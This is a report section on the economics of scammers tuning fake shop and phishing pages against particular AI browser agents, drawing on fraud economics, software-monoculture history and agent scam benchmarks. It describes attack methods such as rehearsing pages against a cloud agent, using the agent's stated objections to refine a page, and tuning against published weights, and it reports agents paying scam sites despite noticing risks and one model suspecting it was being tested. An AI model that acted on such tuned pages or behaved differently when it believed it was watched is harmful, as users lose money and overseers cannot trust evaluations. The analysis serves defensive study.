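*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, rates the risk of one cause producing losses for many policyholders as low or manageable for now, but expects that to change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers. It says that traditional actuarial methods, which rely on past claims, help least in pricing this risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adds that a fault in a widely used model can affect every insurer whose customers deployed it, with no outside event to trigger it and no obvious scale for its severity.

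## Economic models: when it pays a scammer to aim at agents

A scammer who tests pages on an AI model before releasing one can expect far more victims among that model's users, but testing takes time and money. Economic models of fraud help work out when testing is worthwhile.

### The break-even condition

Tuning a page pays if

*N s r* (*q* − *q*₀) *v* > *C*

Here *N* is the number of people who use browser agents, *s* is the share whose agents run on the targeted model, and *r* is the fraction of those agents that reach the page. The page's deception rate is *q* with tuning and *q*₀ without it. Each success earns the scammer *v*, and tuning costs *C*. The formula omits hosting and advertising costs because the scammer pays them with or without tuning.

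Suppose a million people use agents, one agent in a thousand reaches the page, tuning raises the deception rate by 30 percentage points, each success brings in $100 and tuning costs $500. If every agent ran on the same model, the page would get 1,000 visits, and tuning would add 300 victims and $30,000. The scammer therefore recovers the $500 if the model has at least 500/30,000 of the users, or about 1.7%. The break-even share falls in proportion to the cost of tuning:

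| Cost of tuning | Break-even share | Agent users on the model |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 17% | 167,000 |
| $500 | 1.7% | 16,700 |
| $50 | 0.17% | 1,670 |
| $5 | 0.017% | 167 |

If tuning a page costs $500, users would have to be spread evenly over more than 60 models for none to be worth targeting. At $50, it would take more than 600. If Comet's share of agent users matched Perplexity's 0.8% share of web visits to assistants in October, it would be too small to target at $500 but well worth targeting at $50. The Hacker News reported that Guardio tuned a page against Comet in less than four minutes, so the cost could be low, although that time doesn't include building the system that did the tuning. More agent users would have the same effect as cheaper tuning. With 10 million users instead of one million, the break-even share at $500 falls to 0.17%, the same as at $50 with one million users.

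The better ordinary scam pages already work, the less tuning can add. In *ScamWorld*, agents running on six models took the harmful final action on 11% to 35% of scam sites, none of which had been tuned against a model. The rate was 28% for sites built to take payments, but only 2% for sites built to collect credentials, card details or wallet access. Agents never submitted a password, code or recovery phrase included in the user's instructions. Tuning therefore has more room to improve a phishing page than a fake shop, if it works on phishing pages at all.

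### Scalable and targeted attacks

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out much of the economics of online fraud before browser agents existed. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones. Spam is scalable because emailing twice as many people costs the sender very little extra. In a targeted attack, the attacker researches each victim, so attacking twice as many people takes twice the work. Revenue from either kind of attack is the number of people attacked, times the fraction who fall for it, times the average value of a victim.

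Herley considered a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, a targeted attacker who spent an hour at the minimum wage on each person could reach 386 people for the same money. To earn as much from victims of the same value, the targeted attacker would need a success rate about 900,000 times higher. Targeted attackers therefore have to look for unusually rich victims, who are few. Herley argues that most people escape harm despite poor security because an attacker would earn too little from them to justify an hour's work.

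Making a mass attack slightly more personal doesn't solve this. In an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues that Herley cited, generic phishing emails succeeded 16% of the time and targeted ones 72%, a 4.5-fold improvement. In the spam campaign, an improvement that large would justify spending only about $0.00002 more per email, which is too little to pay a person to personalise it. As in the break-even condition, the extra cost must be less than the number of people attacked, times the increase in the success rate, times the value of a victim.

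A tuned page avoids this trade-off because the scammer adapts it once for each model instead of once for each victim. It can be as specific as a targeted attack but costs the same whether ten or ten thousand of the model's users encounter it. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that attackers can currently go deep or go wide "but not both", and predicts that language models will change that. It focuses on attackers who use models to target people. Browser agents would give attackers a second way to get both depth and breadth, even if the attackers wrote every page by hand.

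Herley also noted that scalable attacks tend to become less profitable as they spread. When anyone can automate an attack, the supply of stolen passwords and hijacked computers grows and their price falls. If many scammers tuned pages against the same popular agent, they would compete for the same users, and the $100 in the example would probably shrink. The break-even share would then rise, and some small models would no longer be worth targeting.

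### Why scammers use implausible stories

A scammer who offers someone a share of a Nigerian fortune has to exchange many emails with each person who replies, and most people who reply will never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated these people as the scammer's false positives. Approaching everyone is profitable only if the proportion of people who will pay exceeds

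cost of an attempt / (net gain from a success + cost of an attempt)

If 1% of people will pay, a success has to bring in at least 99 times what an attempt costs for the scammer to break even. A ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on people who are likely to pay.

When potential victims are rarer, a scammer has to be more selective to avoid wasting effort, and so misses most of them. Herley calculated that a tenfold drop in the proportion of potential victims can reduce the number the scammer finds by a factor of a thousand. The scammer also has to find many victims to learn what likely ones look like, but can't find many without already knowing this.

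Agents remove this Catch-22, because a scammer can subscribe to the same product as the victims and learn what deceives it before defrauding anyone. Agents also remove most of the work that follows a reply, since they can fill in a form and pay without encouragement. Fake shops had already saved scammers that work, because an unsuccessful visit costs the scammer almost nothing, whether the visitor is a person or an agent. With no false positives to avoid, the scammer has no reason to tell an implausible story and would do better with a page that looks as ordinary as possible.

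### Turning access into money

Other costs stay the same when the victim is an agent. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, wrote that an attacker's average gain, counting failed attacks, must cover the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. He thought turning access into money was the hardest step. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule lasts for one or two transfers before they start to bounce. Herley concluded that thieves were limited by how many mules they could recruit, and that this was why stolen bank passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. A thief has the same problem when an agent types its user's password into a fake bank page.

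The *v* in the break-even condition should therefore be the amount the scammer keeps. If banks and card companies reverse half the payments, *v* falls from $100 to $50, and the break-even share doubles to 3.3%. Payments that are hard to reverse are worth more to a scammer, and agents don't seem to be much warier of them. In *ScamWorld*, agents went ahead in 22% of the cases where a site directed the payment to a private individual. Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible lowered the deception rate by only one percentage point.

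Herley also pointed out that scalable attacks are easy to notice. An attack that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and rival attackers. A tuned page that deceived most of a model's users would produce a cluster of complaints about one product, giving the vendor a strong reason to investigate. A scammer might earn more by targeting fewer people, which would limit the losses from any one page.

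A scam that sometimes works can still lose money on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, gives the example of guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. The trick may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth. Guardio's demonstration is evidence that one page can deceive one agent, but whether scammers will do this routinely depends on the average return.

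### Macs and the market-share theory

The idea that attackers follow market share is much older than browser agents. For years it was the usual explanation for why Macs had so little malware. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when that would change.

An article carried by MacSurfer in April 2012 describes Adam O'Donnell's calculation of when attackers should switch from PCs to Macs. O'Donnell assumed that every PC ran antivirus software that caught 80% of new malware, that no Mac had antivirus software, and that every infected computer was worth the same amount, *v*. If PCs make up a fraction *f* of all computers, an attack on PCs earns (1 − 0.8)*f v* and an attack on Macs earns (1 − *f*)*v*. The two are equal when *f* is 5/6, so Macs become the better target once they pass about 16.7% of the market.

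Attackers began targeting Macs sooner than that. Securelist's *OS X Mass Exploitation* dates the first aggressive campaigns of fake antivirus software for Macs to spring 2011, when Apple had just over 5% of the worldwide market. In April 2012, when the Mac's share was about 11%, the Flashback Trojan infected 700,000 Macs at its peak. Engadget (2011) cited web traffic counts that put the Mac's share higher in some places, at 11.7% to 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries. An attacker who cared mainly about those countries might already have been close to the threshold.

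O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software on PCs had improved more than he expected, which made Macs more attractive. With a detection rate of 93%, the threshold falls to 6.5%. The article carried by MacSurfer says Apple had passed 6.5% years before Flashback, and by that count the attacks should have started earlier. But on Securelist's worldwide estimate, Macs had only just passed 5% a year before Flashback, which would make the revised figure roughly right. The 93% came from the worst product in a test by the auditor AV-Comparatives. The best product caught 99.7%, which would put the threshold at 0.3%. O'Donnell was right that better defences on PCs make Macs a more attractive target, but a threshold that can be anywhere between 0.3% and 17% is of little use for predicting when attacks will start.

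He acknowledged that the model left out the cost of switching, since malware authors would have to learn to write for a new operating system. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reported that attackers could buy ready-made Windows malware for hundreds or thousands of dollars, but there was no real market for Mac malware, so anyone attacking Macs had to build their own tools. This amounts to a high *C* in the break-even condition, and it may have protected Macs for longer than their market share alone would have. Market share also doesn't explain some attacks on Microsoft's products. SensePost's *apple vs microsoft as a malware target.. stop saying market share* points out that the worms Code Red and Nimda hit Microsoft's web server software when it didn't have the largest share of its market.

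For a scammer, switching between models is probably cheaper than switching between operating systems. A scam page consists of ordinary web content, and a scammer who has automated tuning against one agent can presumably use the same system against another. If so, a small market share would protect users of a minor agent less than it protected Mac users.

O'Donnell's assumption that every computer has the same value also matters, because a rich enough target can be worth attacking whatever its market share. The Defiant's *Jaredfromsubway.eth, Ethereum's Most Active Sandwich Bot, Drained for $7.5M Over the Weekend* describes an attack on a single automated trading program, which profited by placing its own trades around other people's. Over several weeks, the attacker fed it 66 fake token contracts and took more than $7.5 million. The program was not a language model, but the case shows that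 someone will spend weeks preparing an attack on one program if the prize is large enough. A company whose purchasing agent can spend large sums could be a similar target, even if few others use its model.

### Getting agents to the page

The break-even condition also gives the number of visits a scammer needs. In the original example, tuning adds $30 of expected revenue per visit (0.3 × $100), so 17 visits by agents running on the model would recover the $500. Defrauding millions of users takes far more visits. If one agent in a thousand reaches the page and half of those fall for it, a single page would need two billion agent users on the same model to defraud a million of them. With 11 million agent users, the illustrative figure for ChatGPT, the page would defraud 5,500 people and take $550,000. That would be very profitable, but traffic would limit the number of victims long before the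 number of people sharing the model did.

Scammers can buy some of this traffic. *ScamWorld* documents a fake store for the supermarket chain Aldi that reached shoppers through the top sponsored result in a Google search for a television on wheels. The advertisement's landing page redirected to another domain, where the shop displayed false scarcity counters and trust seals with no identifiable issuer. Google's AI summary for the search stated that Aldi didn't sell such a television. An agent shopping for a user would have seen the same advertisement.

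A scammer can spend more on advertising when a page fools more visitors, but tuning a page to agents adds little while agents are rare. If 5% of all visitors fall for a page and each victim loses $100, the scammer can pay up to $5 per visitor. If tuning raises the rate for agents to 50%, that limit rises to only $5.45 when agents are 1% of visitors, but to $14 when they are 20%. Scammers with tuned pages could therefore start to outbid other scammers, and perhaps legitimate shops, as more people delegate their shopping to agents.

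Browsers and hosting companies also limit how long a page can collect visitors. *ScamWorld* describes scam sites as short-lived, citing *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest and colleagues, 2020), a study of the life cycle of phishing attacks. *ScamWorld* started from 88,009 web addresses that people had reported as scams and recovered complete pages for only 9,152, nearly half of them from an internet archive. Some of the other pages may have been incomplete rather than offline.

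Blocklists are slower and less thorough than those short lives might suggest. According to *7 Days Later* (Lee and colleagues, 2025), Google Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing sites, and takes 4.5 days on average to flag the ones it catches. A scammer who needs 17 visits in that time needs about four a day. A blocklist entry also blocks only one address, so the scammer can put the same page up elsewhere without tuning it again. The money spent on tuning is lost only when the vendor changes the model or its safeguards.

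### People as the easier target

The strongest economic reason for scammers to ignore agents is that most visitors to a scam page are still people. O'Donnell's calculation can be adapted to this choice by treating people as the large, better-defended group and agents as the small one. Suppose a scammer must design a page for either people or agents. If people fall for their version 5% of the time and agents fall for theirs 50% of the time, the agent version earns more only when agents make up more than about 9% of visitors. In surveys, 6% of consumers say they would let an agent buy on its own, which suggests that the real share of agents is below that threshold.

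The threshold depends heavily on how easy people are to deceive. If people fall for the page 16% of the time, the success rate of generic phishing emails in Jagatic's experiment, agents would have to be 24% of visitors. The much lower rate in a study by Kanich and colleagues, which Herley cited, can't be compared with an agent's deception rate on a page it has already reached. In that study, about four in a million greeting-card spam emails led to an infection, but the figure counts every email sent, including those that nobody opened. *ScamWorld* didn't test people on its sites, so it has no human deception rate to compare with that of agents.

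A scammer could instead spend $500 on reaching more people. If advertisements cost $1 per visitor and 5% of visitors fall for the page, $500 buys 500 visitors and 25 victims, who lose $2,500 in total. Tuning would have to bring in $2,500 to match this, which raises the break-even share in the original example from 1.7% to 8.3%, so only the most popular models would be worth tuning for.

These comparisons assume that the scammer has to choose between targeting people and targeting agents, but the same fake shop can take money from both. A shop that already attracts human shoppers will receive some agents at no extra cost. If tuning doesn't make the page less convincing to people, any money it takes from agents is additional. If 1% of a shop's visitors are agents running on the targeted model, the shop needs about 1,700 visitors to recover $500 spent on tuning, or 170 if tuning costs $50.

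## The historical record: worms and uniform software

Long before browser agents existed, security researchers argued that it was dangerous for most people to run the same software. Their evidence came mainly from worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without anyone's help. Most worms exploit flaws in particular software, so they spread only among machines that run it.

### The argument against Windows

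The comparison with farming goes back to the first famous worm, which Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in November 1988. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight it, wrote that it would have disabled all 50,000 computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, if they had all run Berkeley's version of Unix. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes a 2002 letter in which biologists wrote that the dominance of a single operating system, Windows, had made it easier to communicate but also easier for viruses to spread.

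The argument became widely known in September 2003 through *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a report by Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier, Rebecca Bace and other security specialists. They argued that because most of the world's computers ran Windows, a flaw in Windows exposed most of them at once. Windows was also very complex, and more complex programs tend to have more flaws. They thought competition was unlikely to solve the problem because Microsoft's practices locked customers in. They concluded that governments should reduce their own dependence on Windows and treat Microsoft's monopoly as a security issue.

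Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, gave two reasons why common software suffers more from malware, and called the extra risk the "monoculture penalty". Attackers prefer common products, which is the market-share theory that O'Donnell tested on Macs. Infections also spread faster through a common product, because each attempt to spread is more likely to reach a machine that runs it. The second reason applies only to attacks that spread by themselves.

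Much of the early reaction was about politics. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy that did business with Microsoft, although eWeek reported that both companies denied Microsoft had played a part. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* noted that the authors had worked with a trade association whose members included Sun Microsystems and Oracle, two of Microsoft's direct competitors.

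Other critics agreed that uniform software was dangerous but doubted that diversity was a workable remedy. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both. Scott Bradner (2004), who had warned about monocultures, called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant". With ten unrelated operating systems, a flaw in one would expose only about 10% of an organisation's machines, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three.

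Geer said in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) that he felt "total vindication". But Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) argued that much of the original case had depended on Microsoft's neglect of security, which the company had since corrected. The probability models also distinguish between users sharing a product and that product being easy to attack. If Microsoft halves the number of exploitable flaws in Windows, its users are safer even though they are still just as uniform.

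### Three worms and a faulty update

Worms are limited natural experiments because nobody assigned software to computers at random. Still, each worm shows how many machines shared a flaw, how quickly an attack reached them and whether a fix arrived in time.

The Morris worm of 1988 ran fully only on two types of computer with Berkeley Unix. It exploited flaws in two network programs, guessed weak passwords and used logins that let trusted machines connect without a password. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) put the size of the internet at 60,000 computers. The usual figure of 6,000 infections is poorly supported. The programmer Paul Graham, who says he was there when people came up with it, recalls someone guessing that the worm had infected 10% of those 60,000. Stoll thought the number was a couple of thousand. By either estimate, at least nine in ten computers escaped,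 partly because many ran other systems.

**Slammer, 2003.** Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. Microsoft had issued a patch about six months earlier, but the owners of those machines had not installed it. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Slammer had no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks and disrupted cash machines and airline flights.

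**Witty, 2004.** Witty attacked firewall products from Internet Security Systems, a much smaller company than Microsoft. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that it infected at most 12,000 machines and reached most of the vulnerable ones in about 45 minutes. The worm started spreading one day after the company published the flaw and a corrected version. Its victims had taken the precaution of installing a firewall, and it gradually overwrote their hard drives. The count may be too low. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the blog of the security firm F-Secure, argued that many machines had crashed before anyone could observe them and that other firewalls had hidden some of the rest.

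Moore and colleagues had predicted a worm like Witty. They reasoned that if a worm could infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes, it could infect 20,000 in under an hour, so uncommon software was no longer safe. A worm that tries internet addresses at random initially grows at the rate

*K* = *sV* / *A*

where *s* is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, *V* is the number of vulnerable machines and *A* is the number of possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. The number of infections doubles every 0.69/*K* seconds. Slammer's average of about 4,000 attempts per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines give a doubling time of about ten seconds. Witty's infected machines sent 357 packets per second on average and 970 at the worm's peak, which gives a doubling time of between 4 and 12 minutes.

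Witty also had a head start, infecting about 160 machines within 30 seconds. Random attempts could not have found that many so quickly, so its author must have used a list of vulnerable machines or machines they already controlled. Growing from 160 machines to 12,000 takes only about six doublings, which fits the 45 minutes that Shannon and Moore observed. Starting from a single machine would have taken about twice as many doublings. If the firewall had had a tenth as many users, the worm would have taken ten times as long to double, but it would still have reached most of them within hours.

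A small user base therefore slows a worm but doesn't stop it. Witty is weak evidence about whether anyone will bother to write a worm for so few users. Its author destroyed data and made no obvious profit, so the attack didn't have to cover its costs as a scam does.

Uniform software can also fail without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects computers against attacks. The update caused Falcon to read memory it had no access to, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many in airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that could no longer start up couldn't reliably receive the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

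| Event | Shared software | Machines | Speed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Berkeley Unix | about 2,000 to 6,000 | about 2,000 within 15 hours | after release |
| Slammer, 2003 | Microsoft SQL Server | at least 75,000 | over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | six months before |
| Witty, 2004 | ISS firewalls | about 12,000 | most vulnerable machines in 45 minutes | one day before |
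| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Falcon on Windows | 8.5 million | 78 minutes | withdrawn after 78 minutes |

Unlike the worms, the CrowdStrike failure came from a vendor that could change the software on millions of machines within minutes, without their owners doing anything. The vendor of a cloud-hosted model has the same power, and a bad update could make every user's agent easier to deceive at once. Releasing each update to a few users first would limit the damage.

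### The case for uniform systems

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier still considered monocultures dangerous, but he identified three flaws in the argument against them that he had signed in 2003.

The first was that computers differ from one another more than potatoes do, the crop whose failure in Ireland in the 1840s is the standard example of a monoculture disaster. Two machines with the same operating system may have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. Schneier's example was the Storm worm, which infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Slammer's 90% is much higher partly because Moore and colleagues counted only vulnerable machines, not everyone who used SQL Server.

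Schneier's second objection was that diversity requires more money and expertise. A company that runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs staff who know both, and he thought one system set up by experts was far safer than two set up by people with less expertise in each. His third was that companies can't achieve enough diversity to matter. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, whereas a company might manage two operating systems. A second system can even make a network less safe, because an attacker who needs only one way in can choose the weaker one.

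Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, had reached a similar view after a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The report of that workshop, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three classes:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes by the people who install and set up a system. Uniformity helps, because experts can design one safe configuration and use it everywhere.
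- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, because every machine has the same errors.
- Trust attacks exploit a machine's willingness to believe other machines. Diversity makes these worse, because an attacker can break into whichever machine is weakest and use it to reach the rest.

The workshop's experts advised the Air Force to go ahead because they believed, without data to confirm it, that configuration attacks were the most common. They also expected attackers to switch to technology attacks once the easy mistakes were gone, so they recommended software that randomly rearranges its memory. An attack written for one arrangement will usually crash such a program instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called a monoculture combined with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

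A page tuned to exploit a weakness in a model most resembles a technology attack, for which Birman and Schneider agreed that uniformity is dangerous. Their point about configuration also applies to agents. A vendor can make every customer's agent ask before paying, while people who assemble their own agents may forget to set this up. A shopper who leaves a well-run product for a less common one with poor safeguards could lose more through the bad configuration than they gain from using something less common.

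Trust attacks matter less to individual shoppers than to companies, because someone who deceives one person's agent gains no access to another's. If a company lets five agents on five different models pay its suppliers, a fraudster can steal from it by deceiving any one of them.

In a later ACM Queue article, Geer himself wrote that the "most head-scratching question" in the debate was whether identical computers help or harm security. He had already written in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) that farming monocultures need ever more energy and fertiliser. The equivalent for software is constant maintenance, and a vendor with many paying customers can afford more of it.

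### Software flaws and model weaknesses

How much the history tells us about Guardio's claim depends on whether a weakness in a model behaves like a flaw in a program.

**Self-propagation.** Every machine that Slammer infected began looking for others, so the worm generated its own traffic, and within three minutes it was trying more than 55 million addresses per second. An agent that pays a fake shop does not send the shop another visitor, so the scammer has to attract every visit. If agents running on the targeted model make up 1% of a page's visitors and half of them fall for it, the page needs 15 million visitors to defraud 75,000 agent users, about the number of machines Slammer infected. If 5% of the human visitors also fall for it, the scammer will defraud about 740,000 of them too.

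A larger market share makes a worm spread faster, but the worm reaches nearly all the vulnerable machines in the end. A scam page reaches only the users who visit it, so doubling the model's share only doubles the number of agent users it defrauds. Ordinary fraud doesn't spread itself, but an indirect prompt injection could spread more like a worm if it made each agent forward the page to its user's contacts.

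Worms are usually reliable because software responds to the same input in the same way. A packet that takes over one unpatched copy of SQL Server will take over most others. AI models are less predictable, so a page that deceives a model once may fail on the next visit.

Programs that rearrange their memory introduce a similar uncertainty, but a failed attack usually crashes the program, which may alert its owner. An agent that rejects a fake shop may go on to another shop, and the scammer loses only the cost of the visit. Randomness therefore exposes a scammer less than it exposes an attacker who breaks into software.

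**Locating and fixing the flaw.** Witty exploited a flaw in one routine of one file, which Internet Security Systems could rewrite. A correct rewrite removes this kind of flaw completely. A model's weakness may be spread over billions of parameters, and nobody can identify which ones make it accept a particular page. A vendor can train the model on examples of the scam, which should make it less likely to accept similar pages but doesn't guarantee it will reject them.

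A fix can also block legitimate activity. Network operators stopped Slammer's traffic with little disruption because very little important traffic used the same channel. Moore and colleagues warned that if a worm had used the web's channel, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself. Scam pages arrive through that channel and look like ordinary shops. A model that rejected every unfamiliar seller would avoid most fake shops, but it couldn't help users find new sellers.

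Vendors can also make the correction in the scaffold, for instance by having the agent ask the user before it pays a seller for the first time. This doesn't require anyone to find the weakness in the model.

Slammer succeeded six months after Microsoft issued a patch because thousands of administrators had not installed it. Witty's victims had only a day to install theirs, and Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on users to install patches had "failed spectacularly". Agents that run on a vendor's servers avoid this problem because the vendor updates them for everyone at once. People who run models on their own devices, and companies that run their own copies, may still have to install updates.

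Defenders also have more time against a scam page than against a worm. Administrators had ten minutes to respond to Slammer, whereas a scam page might need days to collect enough visits. But Slammer was impossible to miss once it began flooding networks, and a fake shop can look normal until customers notice that nothing has arrived. Shannon and Moore similarly compared worms with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that attackers control remotely, and thought botnets were more dangerous because they were harder to detect. If a vendor can correct its model in an hour but doesn't hear about the scam for two weeks, the losses depend mainly on the two-week delay.

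A worm writer can install the target program on their own computer and test against it as often as they like without the vendor knowing. A scammer who tests a page against a cloud agent has to send each attempt through the vendor's servers, under an account that the vendor can limit, investigate or close. The vendor may be able to see one customer repeatedly sending an agent to slightly different versions of the same unfamiliar checkout page. If the vendor looks for this pattern, tuning a scam against a cloud agent should be riskier than testing a worm.

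The advantage disappears if the scammer can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can test against those models in private. A scammer could also tune a page against a published model and hope that it works on a commercial one. Agents can help scammers by revealing why an attack failed, which ordinary programs rarely do. Guardio could improve its page quickly because Comet's traffic included its objections to the page.

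### What carries over to scam pages

The worms support the part of Guardio's claim about preparation. Once an attacker has found a weakness, each additional user of the same software is another potential victim and requires almost no extra development work. Witty shows that the weakness doesn't have to be in a market leader. The same is true of a tuned page, although less reliably than with a worm.

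The worms give much less support to the idea that one page could defraud millions of people at once. Slammer and Witty were fast because each infected computer spread them to others. Storm is a closer parallel, since it relied largely on emails that persuaded people to open a link or an attachment, and it still infected millions of computers. But Storm's creators could not rehearse on their targets, whereas Guardio could rehearse on Comet.

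## Experiments on one model: whether a page fools it every time

Testing a scam page on an agent helps the scammer only if other people's copies of the agent respond in the same way. In the available experiments, a page that has worked once is more likely to work again than an untested page, but it doesn't work every time. A successful test is therefore useful to the scammer, but it doesn't guarantee that the page will fool the copies used by a million other people. Most of these experiments were designed to measure something else.

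### Why copies of one model differ

A model's output is chosen partly at random, but this usually changes nothing because one option is far more likely than the rest. The randomness matters when the top options are about equally likely, for example when a shop looks odd but gives the model no firm reason to stop. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, doesn't remove it entirely. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, set the temperature to zero and still described agents taking different routes through identical tasks.

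Users also phrase their requests differently. Someone who writes "pay the deposit on this flat" has already approved a payment, while someone who writes "find me a flat" has not. Some scaffolds also let the user choose how long the model reasons before it acts.

Memory and logged-in accounts should add further differences between copies of a model. An agent with a record of where its user normally shops might avoid an unfamiliar seller, and a saved card leaves fewer steps between the page and the payment. A scammer's test account has someone else's history or none at all. Experiments usually exclude these differences. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) started every task in a fresh browser with no history, and *ScamWorld* used invented user profiles. Laboratory copies of a model are therefore probably more alike than the copies real people use.

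### 363 rebuilt scam sites

*ScamWorld*, published in November 2026, is the closest test of ordinary fraud on agents. It turned selected scam pages that people had reported into 363 working sites in 26 languages, hosted on the researchers' own machines. It also included 53 legitimate sites, built the same way, to check that agents weren't avoiding scams by refusing to buy anything. Each agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental or buying a course, and the site's log recorded whether the agent took the harmful final action.

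Every scam site displays at least one sign of the fraud before the agent can complete that action. One investment site promises a return of 8,000% after 450 days. About half of the original pages already contained such a sign, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the rest. Real scammers have no reason to add these signs, so a fake shop with nothing visibly wrong might succeed more often than these sites did.

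All six models ran in the same scaffold and had one attempt at each task. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the agents directly whether each site was legitimate or a scam.

| Model | Fell for scam sites | Completed legitimate tasks | Recognised scams when asked | Called legitimate sites scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
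| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

Several of the models tested are not their makers' most capable, so the rates may not apply to the strongest agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash also speculated in 70% of its attempts that someone was testing it. Excluding every attempt in which a model mentioned a test changed no rate by more than eight percentage points.

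When asked directly, the agents recognised 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of the ones they had fallen for. The question invites suspicion, so this doesn't prove they had recognised the same scams while shopping. But in 45% of the attempts where an agent fell for a site, it had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent booking a rental questioned a deposit payable to a private individual, which the site said would not count towards the rent, and then paid it.

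In 317 of the 354 attempts where agents went ahead despite a concern, they cited the user's request as their reason. Sometimes they treated a spending limit as approval for an unexpected fee. These are the agents' own explanations and may not be the real causes. If they are right, many failures are close calls about what the user has authorised, and a small change in wording or a different random draw could change the outcome.

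Agents also rarely looked for information that the scammer didn't control. Of the 492 attempts in which an agent fell for a site, only 13 included a visit to an About, terms, reviews or contact page, and the scammer controls those pages too. The researchers allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites in 100 attempts, but neither model ever did. People who are unsure about a shop might search for reviews or ask a friend, and they would learn different things, whereas agents that rely on the page alone all get the evidence the scammer chose.

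### Adding one sentence to the request

The researchers then repeated the tasks on Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, adding one line to the request that told the agent it might meet scam sites and should check a site before paying or giving out information. The deception rate fell from about 25% to about 1% overall, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks.

As a side effect, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by three points. Most of the drop came from Qwen3.8 Flash, which completed 49 of 53 tasks. Kimi K3 completed all 53, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 52.

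With the warning, the agent stopped and alerted the user in 276 of the 287 attempts in which the three models had originally fallen for a scam. Two users of the same model could therefore get opposite results from the same page if only one of them habitually tells the agent to be careful. A vendor could give every user the same protection by putting such a sentence in the scaffold.

However, nobody tested the warning on a tuned page. The scammer could tune a page against a warned agent as easily as against an unwarned one, and it isn't known how much of the 24-point gain would remain.

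### Estimating the repeat rate

If a model is tested only once on each site, its deception rate is little evidence of whether the same site would fool it every time. A model with a rate of 25% might fall for the same quarter of the sites on every visit, or for every site on one visit in four.

One of *ScamWorld*'s side experiments helps tell these apart. The researchers ran the same three models on all the tasks again, this time telling them that their payments were real and irreversible. This barely changed the overall deception rate, so the second run roughly repeats the first. But of the 1,131 pairs of attempts, there were 77 in which an agent that had fallen for a site now rejected it, and 61 in which an agent that had rejected a site now fell for it. The result therefore changed in 12% of pairs.

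The three models originally fell for scams in 287 attempts, and at most 210 of those scams worked both times, a repeat rate of about 73%. The rate would have been about 25% if the attempts were independent and 100% if the models were perfectly consistent. In the formula that links the repeat rate to the correlation between visits, 73% corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.64, well above the 0.47 of the earlier example, in which a page worked again half the time. The added sentence may have caused some of the changes, in which case the repeat rate for identical requests would be higher.

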